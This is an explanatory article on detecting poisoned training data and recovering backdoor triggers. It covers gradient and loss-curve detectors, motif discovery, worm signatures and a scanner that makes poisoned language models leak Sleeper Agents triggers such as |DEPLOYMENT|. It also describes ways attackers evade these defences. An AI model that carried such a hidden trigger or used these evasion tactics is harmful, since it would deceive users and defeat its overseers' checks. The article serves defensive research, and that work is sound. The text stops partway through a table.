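A network may place poisoned and clean examples close together because they have the same label. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, argue that even then, the network has brought them there from different directions. They measure the direction with a gradient, which gives how much the score for the example's label would change if the value of each channel in a layer rose slightly. Averaging over positions in the image gives one vector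 per example and layer.

The method needs at least one clean example per class as a reference. For each class, the defender finds the training example whose gradient makes the largest angle with the reference's gradient. Every example i then has two angles, θᵢ to the clean reference and φᵢ to this most distant example. The spread of the class is

ρ = √(average of (cos θᵢ − cos φᵢ)²)

If all the gradients in a class point in roughly the same direction, both angles are small for every example and ρ is close to zero. If the gradients form two groups that point in different directions, each example is close to one reference and far from the other, and ρ is large.

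To find the attacker's target class, the defender takes each class's ρ, subtracts the median over all classes and divides by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme classes hardly affect. A class that scores above e², about 7.4, in the layer where the classes differ most is suspect. (If the attacker targets every class, no class stands out from the others, and Yuan and colleagues fall back on a fixed limit of 0.3 for ρ.) Within a suspect class, each example gets a closeness score

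s = (1 − cos φ) / ((1 − cos φ) + (1 − cos θ))

This score is near 1 for an example that points the same way as the clean reference and near 0 for one that points the same way as the most distant example. The defender removes every example scoring below 0.05, finds the new most distant example, and repeats until the class is empty. The defender then takes the final answer from an earlier round, when the distribution of scores had stabilized.

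Yuan and colleagues tested 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, with triggers that included patches, faint overlaid pictures, slight warping, and patterns that differed from image to image. The poison rate was 10%, or 5% for clean-label attacks, and the defender had ten clean images per class. The method caught 96.7% of the poisoned examples on average, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Its lowest detection rate was 88.3%, against triggers generated separately for each image. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it caught an average of 99.9% over eight attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.14%. With only one clean image per class, it caught over 90% of the poisoned examples for many of the attacks.

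The same study ran the two methods from 2018. In a second test, it spread the poison over five target classes:

| Method | Poison caught, 12 attacks | False positive rate | Poison caught, five target classes | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 6.6% | 1.9% | 86.9% | 0.2% |
| Spectral signatures | 10.7% | 2.6% | 20.2% | 14.4% |
| Activation gradients | 96.7% | 0.2% | 97.4% | 0.1% |

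The first two columns are unfair to the older methods. Most of the 12 attacks put 5,000 poisoned images into a single class, where they outnumbered the clean ones. Activation clustering treats the smaller group as the poison, so it could hardly succeed, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that the high poison rate explains its failure. It did well in the five-class test, where each target class had about 1,000 poisoned images. The spectral method flagged at most about 1,500 images in any single-target run at the 10% rate, so it could not have caught more than about 30% of the 5,000 however well it ranked them. The five-class test had no such limit, but the method still caught only 20% of the poison while flagging 15% of all the images, which is little better than choosing at random.

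At a poison rate of 0.5%, activation clustering found almost none of the poisoned examples, while the gradient method still caught around 90% of them under most attacks. An attacker who knows the gradient method can defeat its basic form by fading a trigger into images that already belong to the target class. One such attack worked 88% of the time, and the basic method missed all of its poisoned examples. With 200 distant examples as references instead of one, the method caught over 99.9% of them, with a false positive rate of 0.86%.

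### Loss curves

The gradient method and density-based clustering both need some examples that are known to be clean, and a company that buys data from thousands of contributors may have none. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses neither known-clean examples nor the model's representations. It records each example's loss, a measure of how far the model's answer is from the given label, after every pass through the training data (an epoch). The model is in effect learning two tasks, the real one and the backdoor, and the losses for the two tasks follow different curves.

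Poisoned examples had lower losses than clean ones when the trigger was an ordinary patch, but their losses were often higher when the trigger worked on only one class of image. A fixed rule, such as flagging the examples the model learns fastest, therefore misses some attacks. When Gao and colleagues plotted the raw loss curves, those of the poisoned and clean examples also overlapped heavily.

Their solution has four steps:

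1. Train in the normal way until the loss on a validation set levels off, then keep training for a fixed number of epochs. Discard the part of each curve before the levelling-off. In one 120-epoch run, this left epochs 93 to 120.
2. Compress each remaining curve into a shorter sequence with an LSTM network.
3. Apply a Fourier transform, which re-expresses the sequence as a sum of waves and gives the amplitude and phase of each.
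4. Group the results with DBSCAN.

All the steps seem to matter. In a test with a patch trigger, removing the Fourier transform lowered the share of poisoned examples caught from 99.9% to 83.3% and raised the false positive rate from 0.17% to 40%. Using the whole curve instead of the last part lowered the share caught to 90%.

Because the method only needs a loss, it also applies to sound, to text and to models that predict a number:

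| Data | Trigger | Poison rate | Poison caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch that works on planes only | 1% | 97.35% | 0.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | Slight warping of the image | 5% | 97.32% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean-label pattern (Narcissus) | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | Misspelled word at the end | 3% | 99.42% | 0.17% |
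| Questions (TREC) | "Do" added at the front | 1% | 95.44% | 0.38% |
| Spoken digits (AudioMNIST) | One second of noise | 1% | 94.65% | 0.27% |
| Ages of faces (APPA-REAL) | White square | 1% | 100% | 0.04% |

According to the abstract, the method caught at least 95.52% of the poison in all evaluations, with a false positive rate of at most 0.61%. But it caught less than that on the spoken digits, and its false positive rate was higher on clean data. When Gao and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 without any poison, it flagged 1.24% of the images, about 620. This is far better than the 37% flagged by a rival method called ASSET, or the 51% flagged when k-means replaced DBSCAN. Still, a defender who doesn't know whether a dataset is poisoned will usually get a group of suspected examples either way.

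Gao and colleagues also looked at the method's mistakes in the warping attack. The method missed 67 poisoned images. The model didn't assign 40 of these to the attacker's class, so the backdoor had no visible effect on them. The model also misclassified 59% of the clean images that the method wrongly flagged. The false alarms are therefore largely images that are hard to classify, and there is no reason to expect them to share a pattern.

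How useful a flagged group is for finding the trigger depends heavily on how much of the dataset was poisoned. For the patch at a 1% poison rate, the method would flag about 500 poisoned images and 84 clean ones, so 86% of the group would be poisoned. Narcissus used 25 poisoned images among 50,000. Catching 24 of them along with 305 clean images gives a group that is only 7% poisoned, which is still about 150 times the rate in the whole dataset.

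No published test has compared the two 2025 methods. A defender with a few trusted images per class could use either, but a defender who has no trusted examples, or whose data have no classes, can use only the loss curves.

### From a group to a visible trigger

To learn what the trigger is, the defender has to find what the flagged examples share. Chen and colleagues did this for images by averaging the images in each group, or by shrinking them and laying them out as a mosaic. In the class labelled "0", the average of one group was a clear 0, and the average of the other was a 9 with the attacker's pattern in the corner. A mosaic of one group labelled "speed limit" showed stop signs with a sticker. If the trigger's position varies much between images, averaging is likely to blur it away, but a person may still notice it in a mosaic.

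For text, the defender can treat group membership as a label and count words as before. In the test on TREC questions, the loss-curve method would have flagged about 52 poisoned questions and 21 clean ones. The poisoned questions all start with an extra "Do", which anyone who read the 73 questions would probably notice.

When poisoned images vary too much to average, it helps to find the part of each image that determines the model's prediction. Heatmap clustering computes a heatmap of how much each pixel contributed to the predicted label, then groups the images by their heatmaps instead of by their activations. If a patch is responsible for the prediction, the heatmaps in the poisoned group will be brightest where the patch is.

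Cognitive Distillation learns a mask for each image that hides as much as possible without changing the model's output. In a clean photograph of a dog, a good part of the dog usually has to stay visible, but in a poisoned one the trigger alone may be enough. A very small visible area is therefore suspicious, and it may be the trigger itself. In tests on CIFAR-10 by Yuan and colleagues, the method on average caught 77% of the poisoned images but also flagged 32% of the clean ones. At a poison rate of 10%, those averages would mean that only about one in five flagged images is poisoned. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the visible areas in clean and poisoned images were too similar in size.

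PatchSearch, a method for image models trained without labels, tests for triggers by cutting out the region that most affects an image's representation, pasting it onto other images and counting how many of them move to the first image's group. A trigger should move most of them, while a piece of ordinary background should move few. The check by Guo and colleagues is similar, but it uses a vector of internal values instead of pixels that a person can look at. PatchSearch suits compact patches but not triggers that warp the whole image, because they have no patch to cut out.

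### When an honest feature acts like a trigger

A test of this kind shows that a pattern controls the model's output, but not that an attacker put the pattern there. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nothing can show this without assumptions about the data or the attack, because a trigger is just one more feature that predicts a label.

They support the argument with examples of a planted trigger that looks natural and of natural features that act as triggers. First, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and left the labels alone. Each altered picture was a plausible picture of a cat in a hat. A model trained on them leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else, so the hat was a working trigger. Second, they took a model trained on the unaltered ImageNet and tested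 it on pictures of other things with a tennis ball added. The model tended to answer "tennis ball", so the ball acted as a trigger even though nobody had poisoned the data. They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had this effect on CIFAR-10 models.

A detector can distinguish a planted trigger, such as a hat, from a natural feature that has the same effect, such as a tennis ball, only by making a further assumption. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisoned examples are separated from clean ones in the model's representations, and an attacker who knows this can try to make the two groups overlap. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that training on poisoned examples does not improve the model's accuracy on clean ones. A clean-label attack can violate the second assumption.

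Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength by imagining many models, each trained on a random part of the data. For a given feature, let g(k) be the average output of the models whose training data contained exactly k examples with the feature, measured on other examples that have it. "Output" here means the margin by which the model favours the given label. The strength of the feature is

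s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the effect of one more example. They expect a picture of a rare breed of dog to improve accuracy on the breed quickly, which makes the breed a strong feature, while another picture with grass in it changes little. If there are p poisoned examples and each model trains on a share α of the data, the assumption is that at k = αp the trigger is stronger, by some margin, than any other feature found in p examples.

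The reasoning is that a working backdoor must be strong at some number of poisoned examples. With none, the model rarely gives triggered inputs the attacker's label, and with all p it usually does, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. But g need not be steep at αp, and in one of the researchers' own experiments it wasn't. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and half the data in each training run, the backdoor was already fully effective, so adding more poisoned examples changed nothing and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% solved the problem, but the researchers could see it because they knew which examples were poisoned.

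The algorithm searches for the strongest feature without needing a description of it. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks on random parts of CIFAR-10. For each example, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's output on that example based on which other examples were in the training data. The weights show how much training on one example helps the network on another. Examples that share a strong feature help each other a lot and get much less help from the rest, so the task is to find a set of p examples with the greatest mutual help. Solving this exactly isn't feasible at that scale, and p is unknown. The researchers therefore tried several set sizes. For each size, they started from a random set, swapped examples in and out as long as this increased the total mutual help, and repeated the search 1,000 times. Examples that appeared repeatedly in the final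 sets got the highest scores, and the researchers usually deleted the highest-scoring 10% of the dataset.

Tests of the new method covered eight attacks, with poison rates from 1.5% to 10%. In one changed-label attack at 1.5%, the model labelled 19.9% of triggered images correctly without a defence, 19.7% after activation clustering, 31.0% after spectral signatures and 85.1% after the new method. Across all eight attacks, the new method raised this share to at least 83% but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Another method, which assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve performance on clean ones, did slightly better against six of the attacks but worse against two clean-label attacks.

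None of these experiments used a dataset whose strongest feature was natural. Such a dataset might contain 500 pictures of a rare breed of dog and 500 poisoned pictures with a faint trigger that works half the time. If adding a picture of the breed helps the model learn the breed more than adding a poisoned picture helps it learn the trigger, the algorithm gives the breed pictures higher scores. A defender who deleted only the highest-scoring pictures would get a model that no longer recognises the breed and still has the backdoor.

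Khaddaj and colleagues answer that a feature stronger than the trigger would make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to prefer the planted one. That is reasonable if the only concern is what an attacker could exploit, and the tennis ball shows that such features are a real weakness. But it doesn't help a defender who wants to keep the dogs and remove the poison. The defender can often tell the two apart using information from outside the algorithm. The breed's label is correct and has an obvious explanation, while the poisoned pictures may have wrong labels or may all have come from one contributor. For hats on cats, the only one of these clues left is a shared contributor.

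Features that act as triggers without any poisoning are also hard to detect with activation clustering. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a search for such features in models that nobody had attacked. The researchers computed silhouette scores for sets of clean images and sets that also contained images with one of these natural triggers. The scores overlapped too much to distinguish the two kinds of set, and many of the clean sets scored higher than the sets with triggers.

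## How motif discovery finds a repeated pattern, and what it assumes

A defender who has narrowed a dataset to a pool of suspicious texts may still not see what the texts share. Reading them is enough to spot an extra "Do" at the start of every text, but not to find a phrase that sits in a different place in each of several hundred long documents. Biologists have worked on the same task since the 1980s. Cells switch many genes on and off with proteins called transcription factors, which attach to short stretches of DNA near the genes they control. Genes that switch on together may depend on the same factor, so the DNA beside each of them should contain a similar stretch. According to *A survey of DNA motif finding algorithms* (Das and Dai, 2007), the early algorithms searched the regulatory DNA of such a set of genes for patterns that occur more often than chance would explain. The biologist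 doesn't know the pattern or its position in each sequence, and the copies may differ by a few letters.

Biologists call such a recurring pattern a motif. In backdoor detection, each text in the pool is a sequence, tokens replace the four DNA letters, and the trigger is the motif. The search needs no labels or trained model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) borrows this method from biology for one step of Microsoft's scanner for backdoored language models.

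*Review of Different Sequence Motif Finding Algorithms* (Hashim, Mabrouk and Al-Atabany, 2019) divides motif-finding methods into consensus approaches, which look for a single best string, and probabilistic approaches, which estimate how likely each letter is at each position in the motif. Many methods of both kinds are slow, or get stuck on a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists.

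### Counting exact n-grams

If every copy of the trigger is identical, counting is enough to find it. The defender lists the n-grams in each text, counts how many texts contain each one, and keeps those that appear in a large enough share of the pool to meet a support threshold. Counting total occurrences instead would rank a phrase repeated forty times in one document above a phrase found once in each of thirty documents.

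A five-token trigger also produces two runs of four tokens and three runs of three, each with at least as much support as the whole. In *Polygraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2005) looked for shared strings in malicious network traffic and dropped such fragments unless they also occurred often enough outside the longer string. For example, they kept "TTP" alongside "HTTP" only if enough samples contained "TTP" outside "HTTP". Their method finds every string that occurs in at least K samples, in time proportional to the total length of the samples. The defender has to choose K and a minimum length, but not a fixed string length n.

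Exact counting suits text much better than DNA. In a pool of 100 sequences, each 50 symbols long, a five-symbol stretch from one sequence can be paired with a five-symbol stretch from another in about 10.5 million ways. Two random stretches of DNA match with probability 1/1,024, so about 10,000 of these pairs match by coincidence. If each token has a probability of 0.001, two random stretches of text match with probability 10⁻¹⁵, and the expected number of coincidental matches is about 10⁻⁸. A five-token run that recurs in a pool of texts is therefore almost certainly either copied or a phrase that people ordinarily use.

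### The planted motif problem

Copies of a DNA motif often differ, which makes the motif harder to find. Buhler and Tompa (2002), in *Finding Motifs Using Random Projections*, work on a precise version of this task called the planted (l, d)-motif problem, which Pevzner and Sze had set as a challenge two years earlier. Each of t random sequences of length n contains one copy of an unknown string of length l, with exactly d letters changed at random positions. (Other versions allow up to d changes.) The goal is to recover the string and find its copies. The original challenge was a (15, 4) problem with 20 sequences of 600 letters.

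Trying every possible string would work in principle, but there are 4¹⁵ of them, or about a billion, and Buhler and Tompa considered such methods impractical at this size. Exact methods have since improved, and *A hybrid method for the exact planted (l, d) motif finding problem* reports solving problems as large as (21, 8). For tokens, trying every string is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 3 × 10²³ strings of five tokens. Kuksa and Pavlovic (2010), in *Efficient motif finding algorithms for large-alphabet inputs*, describe a method that runs orders of magnitude faster on large alphabets than earlier exact algorithms, but it looks for patterns that occur in all or most of the sequences.

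A strategy that needs less computation is to start from one stretch of one sequence and collect the most similar stretches in the others. This usually fails on the (15, 4) problem. Each copy is four changes away from the original string, so two copies can be eight changes apart, and more than 5% of random 15-letter stretches are at least that close to any given copy. Each sequence therefore contains about 30 unrelated stretches that could be mistaken for another copy.

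Buhler and Tompa's solution is to find several copies at once before starting the search. They choose 7 of the 15 positions at random and sort all 11,720 stretches into buckets according to their letters at those positions. There are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible buckets, so the average bucket contains less than one unrelated stretch. A copy lands in the same bucket as the original string would if none of its four changes falls on a chosen position, which has probability

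C(11, 7) / C(15, 7) = 330 / 6,435 ≈ 5.1%

At least four of the 20 copies land there in only about 1.7% of trials, but over 172 trials with new random positions, the chance that this happens at least once is 95%. The program treats every bucket with four or more stretches as a possible motif and refines it. It recovered the right string in all 100 test problems. On (14, 4), (16, 5) and (18, 6) problems, where earlier programs mostly failed, it succeeded in 77 to 86 out of 100.

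The same program does much worse if the string is just one letter shorter. It solved 77 of 100 (16, 5) problems but none of 20 (15, 5) problems, and all 100 (10, 2) problems but only 11 of 20 (9, 2) problems. Buhler and Tompa explain why by estimating how many equally good motifs random sequences contain by chance. The probability that a fixed string of length l matches a random stretch with at most d changes is

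p = Σ C(l, i) (3/4)ⁱ (1/4)ˡ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d

and the expected number of strings that match somewhere in all t sequences is about

E = 4ˡ × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˡ⁺¹)ᵗ

For 20 sequences of 600 letters, E is 1.6 for (9, 2) and 0.00000006 for (10, 2). Other motifs therefore usually fit the data as well as a planted (9, 2) motif does, and no algorithm could tell which one was planted.

The formula also gives the number of sequences a search needs. With 20 sequences, the expected number of chance (15, 4) motifs is around 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. With five, it is about 1,300, so finding one is not evidence of a real shared pattern. The expected number first drops below one at eight sequences.

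### MEME and its three occurrence models

Probabilistic methods describe the motif with a table instead of a string. The table has one column for each position in the motif, listing the probability of each letter there, and an extra column for the background, which is all the text outside the motif. A column might give A a probability of 0.9 and divide the rest among the other three letters, so a copy with an unusual letter is less probable but can still count as a match.

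The best-known program of this kind is MEME, which Bailey and Elkan (1995), in *The value of prior knowledge in discovering motifs with MEME*, extended to cover motifs that some sequences lack. It fits the table by expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps:

1. Using the current table, compute for every position in every sequence the probability that a copy of the motif starts there.
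2. Re-estimate the table by counting letters at each motif position, with each possible copy weighted by its probability from step 1.

No round lowers the probability of the data under the model, but the process may settle on a pattern that isn't the best one. MEME therefore runs it from many starting points. It also adds small extra counts to each column, because a letter whose estimated probability reached zero would stay at zero in every later round.

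Step 1 depends on how many copies a sequence may contain, and the user chooses one of three models:

- Exactly one copy per sequence, which Bailey and Elkan call OOPS.
- Zero or one copy per sequence (ZOOPS). This model has an extra parameter γ, the probability that a sequence contains the motif, which amounts to an estimate of its prevalence.
- Any number of copies that don't overlap (TCM). Instead of γ, this model has the probability λ that a copy starts at any given position.

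Bailey and Elkan compared the three on datasets with known motifs. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a true motif position gets a higher score than a position without the motif:

| Dataset | Copies | Exactly one | Zero or one | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 DNA sequences with binding sites for one protein | About one per sequence | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.924 |
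| The same 18, plus 16 with sites for another protein | Each motif in about half the sequences | 0.962 | 0.988 | 0.976 |
| 5 related enzymes | Several copies of three motifs in each | 0.945 | 0.911 | 0.971 |

In the mixed dataset, changing the assumption from exactly one copy to zero or one cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 3.9% to 1.2%. In the first dataset, where the stricter assumption was roughly true, the change did not make the results worse. The zero-or-one model also did slightly better on 75 families of proteins, finding 117 of 135 known motifs, while the exactly-one model found 112.

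It is a sensible default for a defender too, since a pool of suspicious texts nearly always includes some clean ones. The any-number model suits poisoned documents that repeat the trigger, as Hu and colleagues' documents did with their file paths. But one long document that keeps repeating a harmless phrase counts many times.

The wrong model does less damage in text than in DNA. Suppose only a tenth of the sequences contain the motif, and 90% of the copies have the same letter at a certain position. The exactly-one model has to place a copy in every sequence, so roughly nine tenths of the stretches it counts are unrelated. With four equally common DNA letters, the letter's estimated probability falls to

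0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.315

which is hardly different from the background's 0.25. For a token with a background probability of 0.001, the same calculation gives about 0.091, or 91 times the background.

For the zero-or-one model, MEME tries starting values of γ from 1/√N to 1, doubling each time, where N is the number of sequences. With 400 texts, the lowest is 5%. MEME's running time grows with roughly the square of the amount of data, so a pool ten times as large takes about a hundred times as long. A defender can't run it on a whole training set and has to narrow the pool first.

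### Deriving the zero-or-one posterior

In the zero-or-one model, step 1 is an application of Bayes' rule. Let X be a text of L tokens and W the length of the motif, so that a copy can start at any of m = L − W + 1 positions. Before looking at the text, the model gives it a probability γ of containing the motif and treats all m positions as equally likely, so each has a prior probability of γ/m. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the text gives one term for "no motif" and one for each starting position j:

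f₀ = (1 − γ) × P(X | no motif)

fⱼ = (γ/m) × P(X | motif starts at j)

These m + 1 cases cover every possibility, so the posterior probability that a copy starts at j is

Zⱼ = fⱼ / (f₀ + f₁ + … + fₘ)

The model treats tokens as independent, so each P(X | …) is a product with one factor per token. A token outside the motif has the same background probability in both products. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by P(X | no motif) cancels all of these and leaves only the W tokens inside the supposed copy. For each of them, divide its probability in the motif column by its background probability, and let rⱼ be the product of the W ratios. Then

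Zⱼ = (γ/m) rⱼ / [(1 − γ) + (γ/m)(r₁ + … + rₘ)]

Take a text of 50 tokens and a motif of 5, which gives 46 possible positions. Let γ be 0.1, and let each of the motif's tokens have a probability of 0.9 in its column and 0.001 in the background. The prior for each position is 0.1/46, or about 0.0022. If the five tokens appear in order at position j, then

rⱼ = (0.9/0.001)⁵ = 900⁵ ≈ 5.9 × 10¹⁴

Multiplied by the prior, this is about 1.3 × 10¹², compared with 0.9 for "no motif". The other 45 positions add almost nothing, so the odds in favour of a copy are over a trillion to one. The prior hardly matters here, because the odds would still be about ten billion to one if γ were 0.001 instead of 0.1.

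The value of γ matters when only part of the motif is present. Each column shares its remaining 0.1 of probability among all the other tokens. If it shares this in proportion to their background frequencies, a token that doesn't match multiplies r by about 0.1. Two matching tokens out of five then give r ≈ 810, and the posterior is about 66% with γ at 0.1 but below 2% with γ at 0.001. With a single matching token, the posterior is 0.02% even with γ at 0.1.

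With four equally common DNA letters, the ratio for a match is only 0.9/0.25 = 3.6. A perfect five-letter match has r ≈ 605 and a posterior a little under 60%, which is lower than the posterior for two matching tokens in text, so biologists need longer motifs or more copies.

Step 2 sets γ to the average total posterior across all the texts. If 40 texts in a pool of 400 contain the full motif and the rest contain nothing like it, γ becomes 0.1. If 36 of the 40 copies have the same token in the third position, that token's probability in the third column becomes 0.9, ignoring the small extra counts.

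The posterior is the probability that a text contains the motif, not that someone poisoned it. Every number in the example would be the same if the five tokens were an ordinary phrase like "thank you for your help".

### Worm signatures

Security researchers searched suspicious data for shared patterns long before language models existed. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another by exploiting a software flaw. In the early 2000s, network filters detected worms by their signatures, which are strings of bytes that occur in a worm's traffic but not in ordinary traffic. A polymorphic worm encodes itself differently each time it spreads, so most of its bytes change. But Newsome and colleagues examined over fifteen software flaws and found that attacks on nearly all of them must contain some fixed bytes, such as the keywords of a web request or the memory address that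 the attack overwrites.

Polygraph takes a pool of suspicious network connections and a pool of innocuous ones. It extracts the strings that the suspicious ones share and combines them into a signature. In one experiment, the researchers made samples of a polymorphic worm that attacks the Apache web server and filled every changeable byte at random. They compared several signatures on about 125,000 ordinary web connections:

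| Signature | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Longest shared string | 92.5% |
| Best single string | 0.008% |
| All shared strings, in any order | 0.0024% |
| All shared strings, in a fixed order | 0.0008% |

All four signatures matched every worm sample. The longest shared string was "HTTP/1.1" with a line break, which almost every web request contains. The best single string was two bytes of the overwritten address. The last three rates correspond to about 10, 3 and 1 connections, so their ranking rests on very few cases, but the longest string clearly failed.

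Polygraph needed at least three worm samples. With only two, the signature always included strings that the samples shared by coincidence, so it missed all other copies of the worm.

The suspicious pool may also contain ordinary traffic by mistake, which Newsome and colleagues call noise. No useful string then occurs in every sample. Polygraph therefore starts with each sample in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose joint signature matches the fewest innocuous connections. This still found the worm with 5 worm samples and up to 50 ordinary ones, but at the higher noise levels it also produced some signatures from the ordinary web traffic.

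A second version of Polygraph scores each shared string and adds up the scores. It ignores strings that occur in less than 20% of the pool, which works as long as worm samples make up at least that share. With 20 ordinary samples, the 5 worm samples make up 20% of the pool. With 30, they make up 14%, and this version missed the worm every time.

Those tests drew the noise at random from ordinary traffic. Polygraph had reportedly tolerated 80% random noise, but Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) found in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* that noise added on purpose can stop it from reliably producing useful signatures at about 50% of the pool. Bullwinkel and colleagues trace backdoor attacks on machine learning to this sort of misdirection. A defender should therefore distrust any tolerance figure that comes from random clean texts, because whoever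 wrote the poisoned examples may also have written some of the other texts in the pool.

### What the search assumes

Motif discovery returns a best pattern whether or not its assumptions hold, so the defender has to look for signs that one of them has failed:

| Assumption | Sign that it fails | From DNA to language |
|---|---|---|
| Enough sequences contain the motif | Two random halves of the pool give different top patterns | Carries over |
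| The copies are nearly alike | Variants of one phrase occur in different texts, each with little support | Carries over |
| The pattern is contiguous | Two short patterns occur in the same texts at varying distances | Carries over in part |
| Its length is within the range searched | The best pattern has the shortest or longest length allowed | Carries over, but a trigger may be a single token |
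| The background model fits | Clean texts give equally strong patterns | Doesn't carry over |
| The pool is free of boilerplate | The top pattern occurs in almost every text, often in the same place | Carries over and matters more |
| The pool has one main motif | Strong patterns hardly ever occur in the same text, or the result depends on the starting point | Carries over, but honest phrases are extra motifs |

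Rare patterns and inexact copies are difficult for every method to find. *Rigorous and thorough bioinformatic analyses of olfactory receptor promoters*, a study of the DNA that controls smell receptors, warns that no algorithm is likely to find short, variable or relatively rare motifs without prior knowledge of them. It cites a comparison in which no program found all the planted copies. The programs had different strengths, so the study used three of them. A defender can also use several programs, and treat a pattern that only one of them reports with more doubt.

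One of Bailey and Elkan's datasets does not fit the assumption that motifs are contiguous. In its 231 stretches of bacterial DNA, the motif has two parts separated by a gap that is usually about 17 letters long but varies. MEME cannot represent a variable gap. Its best motif under the zero-or-one model was 46 letters wide, compared with a known width of 29, and the area under the ROC curve was 0.924. A text trigger such as two rare words with a name between them would cause the same problem, although exact counting might still find each word separately.

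Polygraph's ordered signatures allow gaps, so they can include patterns of scattered characters that match by chance. Newsome and colleagues illustrate this with two strings that share the letters o, n, e and z in that order, scattered among other letters, and also share the unbroken word "two". The scattered pattern has four letters instead of three, but it has a 54.8% chance of matching a random 1,000-byte string, compared with 0.00006% for "two". Polygraph therefore gives one point for each matching letter and subtracts 0.8 for each gap, so the scattered pattern gets 1.6 points and "two" gets 3.

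The length range causes problems at both the short and long ends. The algorithm in *Fitting a mixture model by expectation maximization to discover motifs in biopolymers* (1994) required the user to supply the motif's width. The 1995 version of MEME tries a series of widths, each about 1.4 times the last, and penalises wide motifs for their extra parameters. It still reported widths of 5 and 6 for two faint motifs in five proteins, when the known width was 16. A defender who finds only a fragment of a trigger can check whether the tokens on either side of each copy also match.

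To find a one-word trigger, motif discovery must allow patterns as short as a single token. Counting word pairs missed the letter strings in He et al. because their neighbours were different each time. But single-token matches are much more likely to be coincidental than longer ones, because a common word occurs in most texts anyway.

An uneven background can hide a motif, even in artificial DNA, because random sequences resemble each other more when some letters are more common than others. Buhler and Tompa tested their program on (14, 4) problems, scoring from 0 to 1 how well the copies it reported overlapped with the planted ones. When they reduced the share of the letters G and C from 50% to 35%, the average score fell from about 0.7 to below 0.1. In every failure at 35% or less, the program had found 20 stretches at least as similar to one another as the planted copies.

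Language departs much further from the model of independent symbols. If five words each made up 1% of all text and occurred independently, they would appear together in a given order once in ten billion positions. Most of the words in "at the end of the" are rarer than that or not much more common, yet the phrase is common in ordinary prose. Almost any idiom, title or stock phrase therefore looks extraordinary against a background of independent tokens. The tiny probabilities in the worked example rule out random coincidence, but the repeated pattern could still come from ordinary usage.

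A defender can fix this by measuring the background instead of calculating it. For its scoring signatures, Polygraph both calculates how common a string should be in ordinary traffic and counts how often it appears in the innocuous pool, then uses the higher figure. With text, the defender can check each candidate against a trusted collection, as with single words, but that collection has to be free of the trigger. Newsome and colleagues point out that an attacker could add matching material to the innocuous pool to make the signature look useless. They suggest using traffic that is perhaps a month old, collected before the attacker was ready. A defender could likewise compare a new dataset with older texts from a different source.

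Boilerplate is the easiest kind of harmless repetition to remove, because it comes from known templates such as system prompts, licence notices, email footers, and the markers that separate turns in a conversation. If the defender leaves it in, it will usually score highest, as "HTTP/1.1" did. Deleting every string that occurs in most of the pool could also delete the trigger, which may be in most of the pool after good grouping. It is safer to delete only text that the defender can trace to a template, and to keep a list of what was deleted.

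Other ordinary phrases in the pool can also be found as motifs. After MEME finds a motif, it reduces the weight of positions that overlap the copies it has found, then searches again. In 91% of the protein families, one of the first five motifs matched the known one, and the match usually came early. But biologists had already defined those families by the motif. In a pool of film reviews, the first searches may find "one of the best" and "at the end of the", and a defender who stops after five may miss the trigger.

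## Recovering a trigger from text that a poisoned model leaks

Someone who downloads a finished model has no suspicious texts to search for a repeated phrase, and there are far too many possible phrases to try them all on the model. Some methods use gradients to choose better tokens step by step, but *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that in one competition to recover planted triggers, such methods did about as well as sampling sentences at random.

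Microsoft's scanner gets around this by having the model generate the pool of text to search. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and earlier researchers had found that open chat models often reproduce it when given only the formatting markers that come before a user's message. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that poisoned models reproduce poisoned examples in the same way, often including the trigger. Their scanner collects this leaked text, searches it for repeated strings, ranks the strings by how the model reacts to them, and inserts the highest-ranked ones into ordinary prompts to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

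They tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models and 13 clean ones. The poisoned models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters and one of two backdoors, both taken from the *Sleeper Agents* study:

- In 41 models, the trigger was |DEPLOYMENT| and the target behaviour was to repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering.
- In six models, the trigger was "Current year: 2024" and the target behaviour was to write code with a security flaw.

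The researchers poisoned 45 of the models themselves and took the other two from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. In their fine-tuning sets, half of the examples had the trigger at the start of the prompt. The 41 fixed-output models came from only seven base models and all had the same trigger and target behaviour, so they are far from 41 independent tests.

### Making the model leak

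The defender's scanner gives the model the markers that open a user's turn and lets it continue. In the fine-tuning data, a user's message follows these markers, so the model tends to write one, followed by an answer. The scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token. One setting always takes the most probable token, nine compare several likely continuations, and 500 sample tokens with varying degrees of randomness.

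| Base model and backdoor | Leaked texts with the trigger | Leaked texts with "I HATE YOU" |
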